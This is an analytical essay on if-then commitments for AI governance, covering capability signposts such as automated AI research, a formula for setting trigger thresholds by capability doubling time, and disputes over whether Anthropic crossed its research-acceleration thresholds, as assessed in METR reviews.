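An *if-then commitment* ties an action to a signpost. The company or government promises to take a specific measure if a specific capability appears. For example, a company might promise that once AI can run a week-long research project alone, no model may edit the code that trains its successor. People who disagree about timing can agree on such a promise, because those who think the capability is decades away don't expect to have to carry it out soon. A commitment also needs an agreed test and someone with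 the authority to act on the result. Without these, managers can argue about whether the condition has been met until it is too late for the measure to help.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND proposed two of the clearest signposts for AI. The first is a system that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. In February the AI Futures Project said that if AI progressed as fast as in *AI 2027*, it would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The length of tasks AI could complete was then growing slightly faster than that, so AI should be reaching RAND's first signpost on benchmark tasks about now. The signpost still looks some way off in everyday research, where OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Before using this signpost, planners would have to decide which kind of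 project counts and how often AI must succeed.

RAND's second signpost is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace there has doubled, AI accounts for

0.8 × (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 40%

of current progress. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would make AI's share anywhere from 18% to 53%. But a share of progress isn't the same as a share of work done without people. Anthropic told METR that AI was mainly assisting its researchers, so the second signpost hasn't appeared if automation means that AI does the work alone. It may not be far off. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

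### How early the trigger has to come

A trigger is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Suppose a measure takes *m* months to prepare, and the capability that makes it necessary doubles every *d* months. During the preparation, the capability doubles *m*/*d* times, so work must begin when it reaches

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(*m*/*d*)

FutureSearch reported in April 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months, down from an earlier estimate of 5.5 months. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes faster growth on a test of how well AI designs experiments and interprets results, where performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

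The table assumes that a measure takes a year to prepare and must be ready when AI reaches an invented danger level, the ability to complete 16-week projects.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Trigger as a share of the danger level | Length of project at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 2.2 | About 1/4.5 | 3.5 weeks |
| 4 months | 3 | 1/8 | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 4 | 1/16 | 1 week |

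If the company waited for three-week projects instead, it would have less than ten months to prepare if the doubling time were four months, and about seven months if it were three. Once AI has passed the trigger, the company can either prepare faster or slow the growth in capability. Karnofsky's Magma could make up a shortfall of a few months by delaying deployment, but a company with close rivals might not be able to.

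Measures that take longer need much earlier triggers. If the technology for verifying an AI treaty takes the full two years to develop that Scott Alexander allowed for, *m* is 24. With *d* = 4, the trigger is 1/64 of the danger level, or projects of about ten hours. Governments shouldn't wait for a signpost before starting on measures this slow, because any signpost dramatic enough to persuade them would probably come too late.

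The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time is four months for the first half of the year and two months for the second, the capability doubles 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 times. The trigger then has to be at about 1/23 of the danger level instead of 1/8. Given what METR found at Anthropic, a planner should at least check whether a measure would be ready in time if growth sped up like this. Setting every trigger this low would produce more false alarms, so the lowest triggers suit preparations that are cheap or useful anyway.

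### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic has already faced a dispute of this kind over its own thresholds for AI research. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the company's report had a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

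No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the later evidence, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

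Surveying staff doesn't settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in the later study, staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Capabilities were advancing only about twice as fast. Staff may exaggerate the benefit, or faster individual work may not speed up the slowest parts of research.

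Even a simple milestone can be ambiguous. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026) predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but its author looked more closely and found the result less certain. Companies do sometimes declare that they have crossed a threshold. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as having a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. When the evidence is less clear, a commitment could require action as soon as the company can no longer rule out that it has crossed the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic's private statement in August would have been enough to require action.

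Benchmarks can also stop working as signposts. Once the best models score close to 100%, further progress no longer shows, and a planner might mistake the flat line for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the August grading because they were old, and it expects the length of tasks to become harder to measure as AI improves. In the same update it began to forecast the automated coder from two other measures as well: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. It wanted alternatives because nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, and because people disagree about how sharply the growth in task length will speed up. Unlike a benchmark, neither new measure has a maximum score. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months,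 and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

Estimates based on task length, revenue and the speed-up of programmers gave similar dates, which reassured the AI Futures Project team. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and the team admits that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

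The best evidence is often private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. This worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments relying on a conclusion they can't examine. Governments could ask to see the full report in confidence. They should also attach their triggers to companies' internal models, not just released ones.

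Finally, a review can take so long that the models it covers are out of date by the time it is published. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October. METR published its verdict on the company's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months.

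Planners can allow for this by adding the length of the review to the preparation time. With a four-month doubling time, adding a four-month review to a year's preparation lowers the trigger from 1/8 of the danger level to 1/16. Planners can also bar a company from using a new model in its own research until reviewers have finished. A slow review then delays the company, instead of letting it keep going while the reviewers fall further behind.
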